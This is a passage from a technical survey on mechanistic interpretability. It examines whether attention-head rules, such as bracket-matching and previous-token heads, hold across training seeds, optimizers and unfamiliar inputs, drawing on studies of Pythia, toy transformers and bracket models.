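| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

A rule that fits one seed perfectly could still fail on 19 of every 20 seeds. Huang and colleagues' ten letter-counting models all yielded the same program. With 95% confidence, that result implies that the rule holds on at least 74% of seeds. One failure among the ten would lower this bound to 61%.

The formula requires defining "holds" in advance, for example as at least 90% agreement at the positions where the rule and the best trivial rule differ. The seed that inspired the rule doesn't count towards $n$. The bound covers only models with the same design, data and training settings.

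*The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduces the Multi-Bootstrap for results that depend on both the seed and a finite test set. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the data to measure how much a result varies. It suits average scores better than a perfect record on a handful of seeds. If a rule holds in all five seeds, every resample of those seeds is also perfect, so the bootstrap estimate of uncertainty about the success rate is zero. The formula above gives a lower bound of 55% for that rate.

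### Carrying a rule to a new seed

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, as *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* points out, so head 2 in one model has no special relation to head 2 in another. The head that follows the rule may also be in a different layer, or several heads may share its work. The analyst therefore has to search again in every new model, which brings back the selection effect. This procedure keeps it under control:

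1. **Freeze the rule.** This includes how it breaks ties, what it does when nothing matches, which query positions count, and the threshold for success.
2. **Choose the head on one set of texts.** In each new model, run the rule against all the heads that the hypothesis allows and take the best match.
3. **Score that head on another set of texts.** Give each baseline rule its own search for the best head, so that it has the same advantage.
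4. **Report every seed.** If five seeds score 96%, 94%, 97%, 41% and 95%, the average of 85% describes none of them. With four successes out of five, the lower bound is 34%.

If the rule fails in a new model, the analyst may want to revise it. The analyst then needs to test the revised rule on models trained from seeds that played no part in the revision.

Step 2 uses the rule to find a head, whereas Bali and colleagues matched heads directly to each other. They trained 50 copies of each of their smaller designs and five of GPT-2-small, then compared attention patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns are proportional and 0 when they don't overlap. The best match for most heads was at a similar depth, but heads in the middle layers often matched heads in neighbouring layers, so a search restricted to the original layer could miss the right head.

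Attention sinks can dominate cosine similarity. If two heads both put 0.8 of their attention on the first token and each puts the remaining 0.2 on a different token, their similarity is still 0.94. Similarity also fell sharply when Bali and colleagues lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. Part of that fall probably comes from the causal mask, which leaves early positions few tokens to attend to. A match on short prompts is therefore weak evidence that two heads follow the same rule on long ones.

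In deeper layers, the heads that were hardest to match also tended to matter more to the model's predictions, though the correlations were small and noisy. If the pattern is real, the heads whose rules carry over most easily may not be the ones researchers most need to understand.

### Previous-token heads in Pythia

`previous_token` is about the easiest rule to carry over from one training run to another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* tested it on nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each head's score was its attention mass on the previous token, averaged over sentences from ten stories. The score of the highest-scoring head followed almost the same curve during training in every seed of a given model size, with an average correlation of 0.99 between pairs of seeds.

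The correlation of 0.95 between models of different sizes is less impressive than it sounds, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The common starting point, around training step 1,000, is more informative, though larger models started slightly earlier. They also reached higher peaks.

In the smallest model, Pythia-14M, these heads tended to appear in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. The results on location also changed when the score was attention to the previous token divided by attention to the current one, but the results on timing did not.

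Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, searched the same nine seeds of Pythia-14M for attention heads that help with ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", the first word shows that the lamb is food, while in "friendly lamb" it suggests an animal. They measured attention from the ambiguous noun to the word before it at all 154 available training checkpoints. The head with the most attention to that word was in layer 3 in roughly half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest, but in both cases its attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

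These heads may be the previous-token heads. They appear at about the same time and in the same layers, and the disambiguating word always comes directly before the noun. In the main Pythia-14M model, the most attentive head gave the disambiguating word an average weight of 0.76, but in phrases like "friendly sort of lamb" it attended mainly to "of".

If the timing claim held in all nine seeds, the lower confidence bound on the share of seeds where it holds is 72%. Someone who had studied one model might reasonably have claimed that "this head forms in layer 3", but that claim fails in about half of the nine. "Layer 3 or 4" seems to fit all nine, but it only describes these seeds until someone tests it on others.

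### Six models that remember a code

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model from six seeds on children's stories mixed with a memory task, in which the model had to recall a secret code word mentioned earlier in the text. All six models learned the task, but with different heads. Xu found these heads by looking for ones whose outputs varied in many directions from one text to the next, then tested them by deletion.

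In the first model, the method picked four heads in layer 0, the first layer. Deleting all four lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while deleting four other heads in that layer had no effect. The four heads each placed 14% to 27% of their attention on the code word, and no other head in the layer placed more than about 6% there. Deleting any single head left accuracy at 60% or higher, so more than one head contributes, and testing them one at a time would understate their importance.

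In the other five models, the method picked heads in layers 5 to 7. A head in the first layer can find the code word only from the tokens and their positions, which is possible because the codes come from a fixed list of 512. Heads in later layers could also use the surrounding words, such as "the secret code is". The rule "attend to the code word" might match heads in all six models even if the heads find it in different ways.

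Xu also deleted the four heads in the second model that have the same numbers as the first model's heads. Accuracy fell from 53% to 25%, about as much as when Xu deleted the second model's own heads. Xu concludes that both models use these four heads. The control deletions in the second model were in layers 6 and 7, though, so deleting *any* four heads from its first layer might do similar damage. Since head numbers are arbitrary, this explanation seems at least as likely as two seeds producing the same four heads.

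Random choices in a control can also mislead. In Pythia-1B, Xu deleted randomly chosen heads to see whether any deletion would harm induction. The intact model got 4% of the answers right. With one random set of heads deleted, it got 36% right, and an analyst who stopped there could have concluded that those heads had been suppressing induction. Eight more random sets averaged 8%, ranging from under 1% to 28%, and Xu couldn't find a consistent explanation for the first result. The seed only selected which heads to delete, so all nine results come from a single training run.

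### One explanation for 151 models

The best evidence that an explanation can still hold after retraining comes from a very simple model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained transformers with one layer and one head to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that one model works by attending more to larger numbers and copying what it attends to. Then they checked this explanation in all 151 models they had trained, each from a different seed.

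In terms of attention, the rule is "attend to the largest number, wherever it is". The attention score before the softmax rose by an average of 1.24 for each step up in the number, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across models. None of 151 values can lie more than about 12 standard deviations from their mean, so the average rise was at least about 0.5 in every model. Larger numbers therefore generally got more attention in all of them.

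A rise of 1.24 gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the integer just below it. If the input is 10, 9, 9, 9, the 10 gets only about 53% of the attention, so the rule picks the right position, but almost half of what the head reads comes from the 9s.

Gross and colleagues also used the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each model. Each proof is a calculation on the model's weights that uses the explanation where it applies and assumes the most harmful values for whatever the explanation leaves out. The calculation is the same for every seed, so the hypothesis stays fixed, and a model that worked differently would get a low guaranteed minimum.

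| Proof | Average guarantee | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| Check attention, copying and the direct path separately | 95.3% | 0.9% |
| Use more of the explanation to shorten the check | 70.2% | 3.3% |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they assume the worst case for each small unexplained error, and these errors add up. But the guarantees vary little between seeds, which suggests that the explanation leaves out about the same amount in every model. Excluding the model that inspired the explanation, it succeeded on all 150 others, which puts a lower bound of 98% on its success rate across seeds. The design made this consistency easy to achieve, since each model has only one head and the computation can't move to another head or be divided among several.

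### When the optimizer changes the mechanism

Two laboratories that train the same design on the same data may still use different optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Bali and colleagues found that switching from the Adam optimizer to AdamW, a variant that handles the shrinking of weights differently, made heads in the deeper models much more similar across seeds but barely changed the quality of the models' predictions. A rule's success rate across seeds can therefore depend on the choice of optimizer, even when that choice has little effect on performance.

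This is easier to see in the majority task, where the model can be small enough for us to understand its mechanism completely. The task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains more 1s than 0s. One hand-written solution sets all query and key weights to zero, so that every position attends equally to the whole string, and then compares the average to a threshold. An analyst could reasonably predict uniform attention from this solution.

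Training with Adam on strings of 11 digits produced a different solution in all ten seeds of a one-layer, one-head model with one-dimensional vectors. Each digit put about three times as much attention on each matching digit as on each non-matching one. With six 1s and five 0s, a 1 puts 78% of its attention on the 1s, compared with 55% under uniform attention. All ten models were perfect on strings of 301 digits. The same design did no better than chance with plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer. AdamW worked as well as Adam in small models, but six of ten seeds failed with 1,024-dimensional vectors.

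So the optimizer affected whether training reached a working solution, and none of the Adam runs reached the one suggested by theory. Consistent results across seeds don't support the analyst's rule if the runs all learned a different one. Since none of the ten Adam seeds produced uniform attention, the 95% upper bound on how often Adam produces it in this setup is 26%.

### When two networks share an interpretation

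A rule has to be written before it can be carried over to another training run. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks work the same way without first describing how either works. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all such networks, so the test uses a sample. It makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour in question, which should leave the mechanism intact. To compare two networks, it checks whether the internal vectors of one are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, allowing for any linear transformation between them. The score, called congruity, is 0 if the network's own variant is always closer. It is 1 if the other network is closer half the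 time, because this measure then can't distinguish the two.

Sun and Toneva tried this on six RASP programs that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers, and two count them. Each program had 100 variants with different weights and designs. Congruity was high between variants of the same program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the name-completion task that Mahale used, GPT-2 and Pythia models resembled models in their own family far more than models in the other family. This matches earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two families.

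This approach avoids the problem of arbitrary head numbers. It may also suit retrained models, since Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable across seeds than individual heads. But they used different similarity measures for the two, so the size of that difference is hard to judge. Sun and Toneva made their variants by altering existing networks, and they didn't compare models that differ only in training seed. An intermediate score like 0.43 is also ambiguous, because two ways of sorting can imply different attention rules. High congruity between two seeds would give good reason to expect a rule to carry over, but the analyst would still have to find the head and score it.

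## Rules that fit only one task or kind of input

Training with a new seed changes the model but not the test inputs. A rule can therefore fit the model from every seed and still be wrong, because a different rule may make exactly the same choices on all the text tested so far.

### Two rules that agree up to depth two

The `same_depth` rule sends each position to the latest opening bracket at the same depth. A cruder rule never works out the depth at all:

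```
even_distance(i):  return latest(j <= i where tokens[j] is an opening bracket
                                 and i - j is even)
```

Each bracket raises or lowers the depth by 1, so the depths at two positions an even distance apart are both odd or both even. If nesting never goes beyond two levels, every opening bracket has depth 1 or 2. An opening bracket at an even distance from a position at depth 1 or 2 must then have the same depth as that position. So wherever some bracket is still open, `even_distance` and `same_depth` pick the same position.

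A researcher could score both rules on a million such strings and get identical agreement rates. A single string with a third level separates them. Here it is with the start symbol at position 0:

| Position | Token | Depth | `same_depth` | `even_distance` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | [ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | { | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | } | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | ] | 1 | **1** | **3** |

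At position 5 only the round bracket is still open, but `even_distance` picks the curly one, which has already closed.

A researcher can find a separating input without a model by running both rules on many candidate strings and keeping the ones where they differ. Thinking of the rival rule is harder. An input can also be too strange to be useful, because a head that follows neither rule on a bizarre string may still follow one of them on ordinary text.

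### Splits by length, depth and structure

Researchers who don't have a specific rival in mind can hold back a whole class of inputs from training and score the rule on that class. For brackets, there are three common splits:

| Split | Test strings | Example of a rule it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer than any in training | "Attend to a bracket within the last 50 positions" |
| Depth | More deeply nested than any in training | `even_distance`, if training stopped at depth 2 |
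| Structure | A new order of opening and closing brackets | A memorised table with one answer per structure |

Two strings have the same structure if they differ only in their bracket types, as `([]){}` and `{()}[]` do. Sixteen pairs of brackets can form about 35 million structures, so a long random string almost always has a new one.

These splits overlap. Familiar structures tend to be short, so a drop in agreement on new structures may be due to length. Longer strings also tend to be deeper.

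Ebrahimi and colleagues trained models with and without a start symbol on strings of up to 50 brackets, then tested them on strings of up to 126. With two bracket types, both models were almost perfect on strings of 40 to 50 brackets. But the attention maximum followed the last-open-bracket rule on all of these strings in the model with a start symbol, and on almost none in the model without one. On strings of 76 to 100 brackets, accuracy was 93% with the start symbol and 15% without it. Scoring the rule therefore revealed a difference between the models at lengths where both were almost perfect.

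Accuracy and agreement with the rule also had a correlation of about 0.9 or more across lengths, but this is less informative. Both measures count a string as a success only if every scored position is right, so both would fall with length even if the head worked equally well everywhere.

### Counting brackets and matching them

A rule can also fail because the task has changed. Counting brackets is enough when there is only one type, but generally not when there are two. For example, `([` and `[(` contain the same brackets, but the next closing bracket must be `]` in the first and `)` in the second.

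The accuracies of Ebrahimi and colleagues' models on strings of 102 to 126 brackets fit this difference:

| Bracket types | With start symbol | Without start symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 0.006% |
| 4 | 72.4% | 9.1% |

(Four types may be easier than two because the training data for four types also includes strings that use fewer.)

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to size 256, using three model sizes, nine ways of representing position and five seeds. With unlimited depth, at least one model stayed above 90% accuracy at every input size when there was one bracket type, but none did when there were two. This matches what a program can do if it combines information across positions only by counting. But when depth was limited, no model stayed above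 90% at every input size with either one or two types, although counting programs exist for both.

The attention patterns also differ. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted for one bracket type attends equally to every token. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied models with 20 types. When these models had to predict a closing bracket, the second-layer head placed about 98% or more of its attention on the last unclosed bracket, which the closing bracket must match. In versions with 20 to 40 types, blocking attention to that position lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random position.

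Someone who wrote `same_depth` for the 20-type model and applied it to the counting model would conclude that the counting model had no mechanism for brackets. The two models may still have counting in common. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) designed a two-layer solution for several types that implements `same_depth`. The first layer counts and the second matches. A one-type model needs only the counting. Wen and colleagues' proof about uniform attention showed that even a model for several types doesn't strictly need to attend to the last open bracket.

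Matching brackets is only a small part of what a language model does. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports that Pythia-1B, whose training data includes source code, predicts the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time when there are four bracket types. A rule from a specialised bracket model might describe one of Pythia-1B's attention heads, but that would need a separate test.

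### Simplified heads on unfamiliar strings

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on 200,000 bracket strings, using three seeds. The strings had 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. They scored the models on predicting closing brackets at least ten positions from their opening brackets. Accuracy was perfect on structures seen in training, nearly perfect on new structures, and about 75% on strings with up to 20 levels of nesting.

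The second-layer head seemed to follow `same_depth`. Plots of its keys and queries suggested that a vector's direction encoded depth and its length encoded position, so the latest bracket at the right depth would get the highest score. To test this explanation, the researchers removed the information that the plots left out. In one version, they kept only the main directions in which the keys and queries of 1,000 training strings varied. In another, they clustered the keys and queries and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. They then ran the model with the simplified vectors and compared its attention and predictions with those of the original model.

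The simplified model, which kept only four of the 32 dimensions, made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar structures. On new structures its predictions often differed, even though the original was still nearly perfect. Simplifying by clustering gave the same pattern. Someone who trusted either simplification would have underestimated how well the original model generalises.

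On new structures, the simplified heads tended to miss by an even number of positions, much as `even_distance` does. The main directions clearly separated odd depths from even ones but were less good at separating depths of the same parity, such as 3 and 5. Separating odd from even was enough for most familiar strings, which helps explain why the heads did worse on new structures. An eight-dimensional version also did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

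Another simplification puts all of the head's attention on the position that originally received the most. This version matched the original on familiar and new structures, but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings. In the original, some attention leaked to other brackets, which could make the model predict the wrong type even when the correct bracket received the most attention. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues conclude that this simplification, which removes the leakage, overestimates the model's ability at greater depth.

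A hand-coded rule is likely to overstate how well the trained head handles deep strings. `same_depth` works as well at depth 100 as at depth 2, because Python counts exactly. The trained head has to represent each depth as a vector, and in the plots the vectors for unfamiliar depths were less separated. The model could therefore get many deep strings wrong even if the agreement rate on them is high.

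Sharma and colleagues report that attention to the last open bracket stayed nearly perfect on longer and deeper strings, which seems to conflict with this. But judging by the number of strings in each split, they probably divided up the test set to train probes, the small classifiers that read information from a model's vectors. The transformer had trained on strings of up to 512 tokens and ten levels, so these lengths and depths were probably new to the probes but not to the head.

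### An induction head in computer code

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer models that predict the next character of a computer program. They trained the models on Java functions with up to three levels of brackets, then tested them on Java functions with deeper nesting and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and checked how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original model had predicted correctly.

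Predictions changed more often in the new languages than in Java. They didn't change noticeably more often in deeper Java functions, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

The largest gap involved words that had appeared earlier in the same function. One head in the last layer looked like an induction head. Keeping only 16 of the head's 64 dimensions left the model's prediction unchanged for 75% of the characters in repeated words in Java, but for as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The head apparently used the discarded dimensions more in the new languages, so the simplification understated how well induction generalises.

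The researchers got these percentages by simplifying the head's vectors and never scored a program's choice of position, so the percentages don't measure the `induction` rule from earlier. That rule could still pick the right position as often in Go as in Java. But the result means that an explanation of *how* the head finds that position may work in one language and leave out something important in another.

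### Predicting the behaviour of 270 models

Lee and colleagues say that detecting failures to generalise is a significant challenge for interpretability. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had some success with a more modest goal than reproducing a model's predictions one by one. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, they used a model's attention on familiar inputs to predict which of two general rules it would follow on unfamiliar ones.

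In one study, researchers trained 270 transformers with one to three layers to classify strings of round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Every unbalanced string in training had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed either by comparing the two totals or by checking that the brackets nest properly. To find out which rule each model had learned, the researchers tested it on 1,000 strings such as `())(`, which have equal totals but don't nest. A model that only compares totals would wrongly accept these strings.

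All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Of these, 66 accepted every separating string, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. The rest fell in between, including 18 one-layer models that judged these strings by their first bracket. Those 18 can't have relied on that rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the unbalanced ones wrong.

The researchers then looked at attention from the end-of-string token, where the model gives its answer. They called a position a violation if more brackets had closed than opened by then (a depth below zero). A head tracked violations on a string if every violation received more attention than every non-violation, or if every violation received less. The head counted as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

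Nearly all the hierarchical heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always favoured violations. Sign-matching heads favoured violations if the string ended below depth zero, and the other positions if it didn't.

| String | Depths | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` (familiar) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| `())(((` (familiar) | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
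| `())(` (separating) | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 3 | 1, 2, 4 |

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the separating strings. Of the models that rejected most of these strings, 68% had the head. The 96% is less striking because most two-layer models tended towards nesting anyway.

Li and colleagues also tested the prediction on models they had held back. Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

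| Predictor | Held-out models with familiar settings | Held-out models with new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With familiar settings, knowing how a model was trained was more useful for predicting how it would generalise than looking inside it. With a new combination of depth and weight decay (a training setting that shrinks a model's weights), only attention helped. General attention statistics, such as the largest weight and average distance, did slightly better than the hierarchical heads. So attention contains information about how a model will generalise, but the readable rule wasn't the best way to extract it.

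### The heads that switched

On the separating strings, 25% of the sign-matching heads switched and consistently favoured violations. None of the violation-detecting heads made the opposite switch.

The training data may explain why some heads switched. Every separating string ends at depth zero, but a familiar string that ends at depth zero is always balanced, so it has no violations. We therefore can't tell from familiar strings what a sign-matching head does when a string has violations and ends at zero. The rules "favour violations if the final depth is below zero" and "favour violations if the final depth is zero or below" agree on every familiar string that contains both kinds of position, but disagree on every separating string. The heads that switched may have followed the second rule all along.

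When Li and colleagues made all attention uniform, models with violation-detecting heads became worse at rejecting the separating strings, but models with sign-matching heads became better at it. The presence of sign-matching heads predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, yet the heads interfered with it. On familiar strings, the same change lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so a replacement test that used only those strings would have suggested that attention hardly mattered.

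A second experiment used 79 models that turn English statements into questions. In training, the auxiliary verb that had to move to the front was always the first one, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait." The models were then tested on sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where a model that had learned the grammar would move the main auxiliary, "does", and one that had learned to move the first auxiliary would move "doesn't". Of the 59 models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences, 76% followed the grammar. The reported figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did, so checking for such a head only slightly improved the prediction of whether a model would follow the grammar. This is understandable, since a head that picks out the main auxiliary and one that picks out the first auxiliary attend to the same word on familiar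 sentences.

Li and colleagues' success does not contradict the failures that Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues found, because the two studies had different requirements. The simplified bracket models had to reproduce the original's prediction at each position, so losing the difference between depth 3 and depth 5 was enough to cause errors. Li and colleagues needed to predict only one yes-or-no answer per model, and a head could help with that without causing the behaviour or even keeping the same attention pattern. They also knew the two likely rules in advance and had many trained models to compare, advantages that someone with a single language model usually lacks.

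### Using a mechanism to find failures

Understanding a mechanism can also help researchers predict which inputs will make a model fail. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied heads that help a language model decide when to start a new line. In ordinary text, these heads attend from one line break to the previous one. After checking what the heads do in other kinds of text, the researchers inserted "@@" into a prompt. As they had predicted, the heads attended to the inserted characters too. The more an insertion drew attention away from the previous line break, the more it tended to affect the model's prediction of a line break.

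One researcher used a similar approach on toy transformers without MLPs. Each training string repeated a block of six letters four times. The weights suggested that the models would avoid writing the same letter twice in a row, which is usually right for random blocks but wrong for a block such as AABBCC. On strings with doubled letters, the loss rose from 1.24 to 2.31 in a one-layer model whose keys could include the preceding token, and from 1.40 to 2.31 in a two-layer model. These strings were valid training examples, so the models were failing on a familiar kind of input, which the average loss did not show.

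The weights and attention patterns also suggested that the one-layer model copies from the latest block and the two-layer model from the first. Ordinary strings can't separate these rules because all four blocks are the same. The researcher therefore gave the models two different blocks, as in XYZRSTABCDEF, and measured the loss on two possible continuations:

| Continuation | One-layer model | Two-layer model |
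|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first block | 0.99 | **0.73** |
| Repeat the latest block | **0.73** | 6.42 |

Both models preferred the continuation that the researcher had predicted, though the one-layer model's preference was mild.
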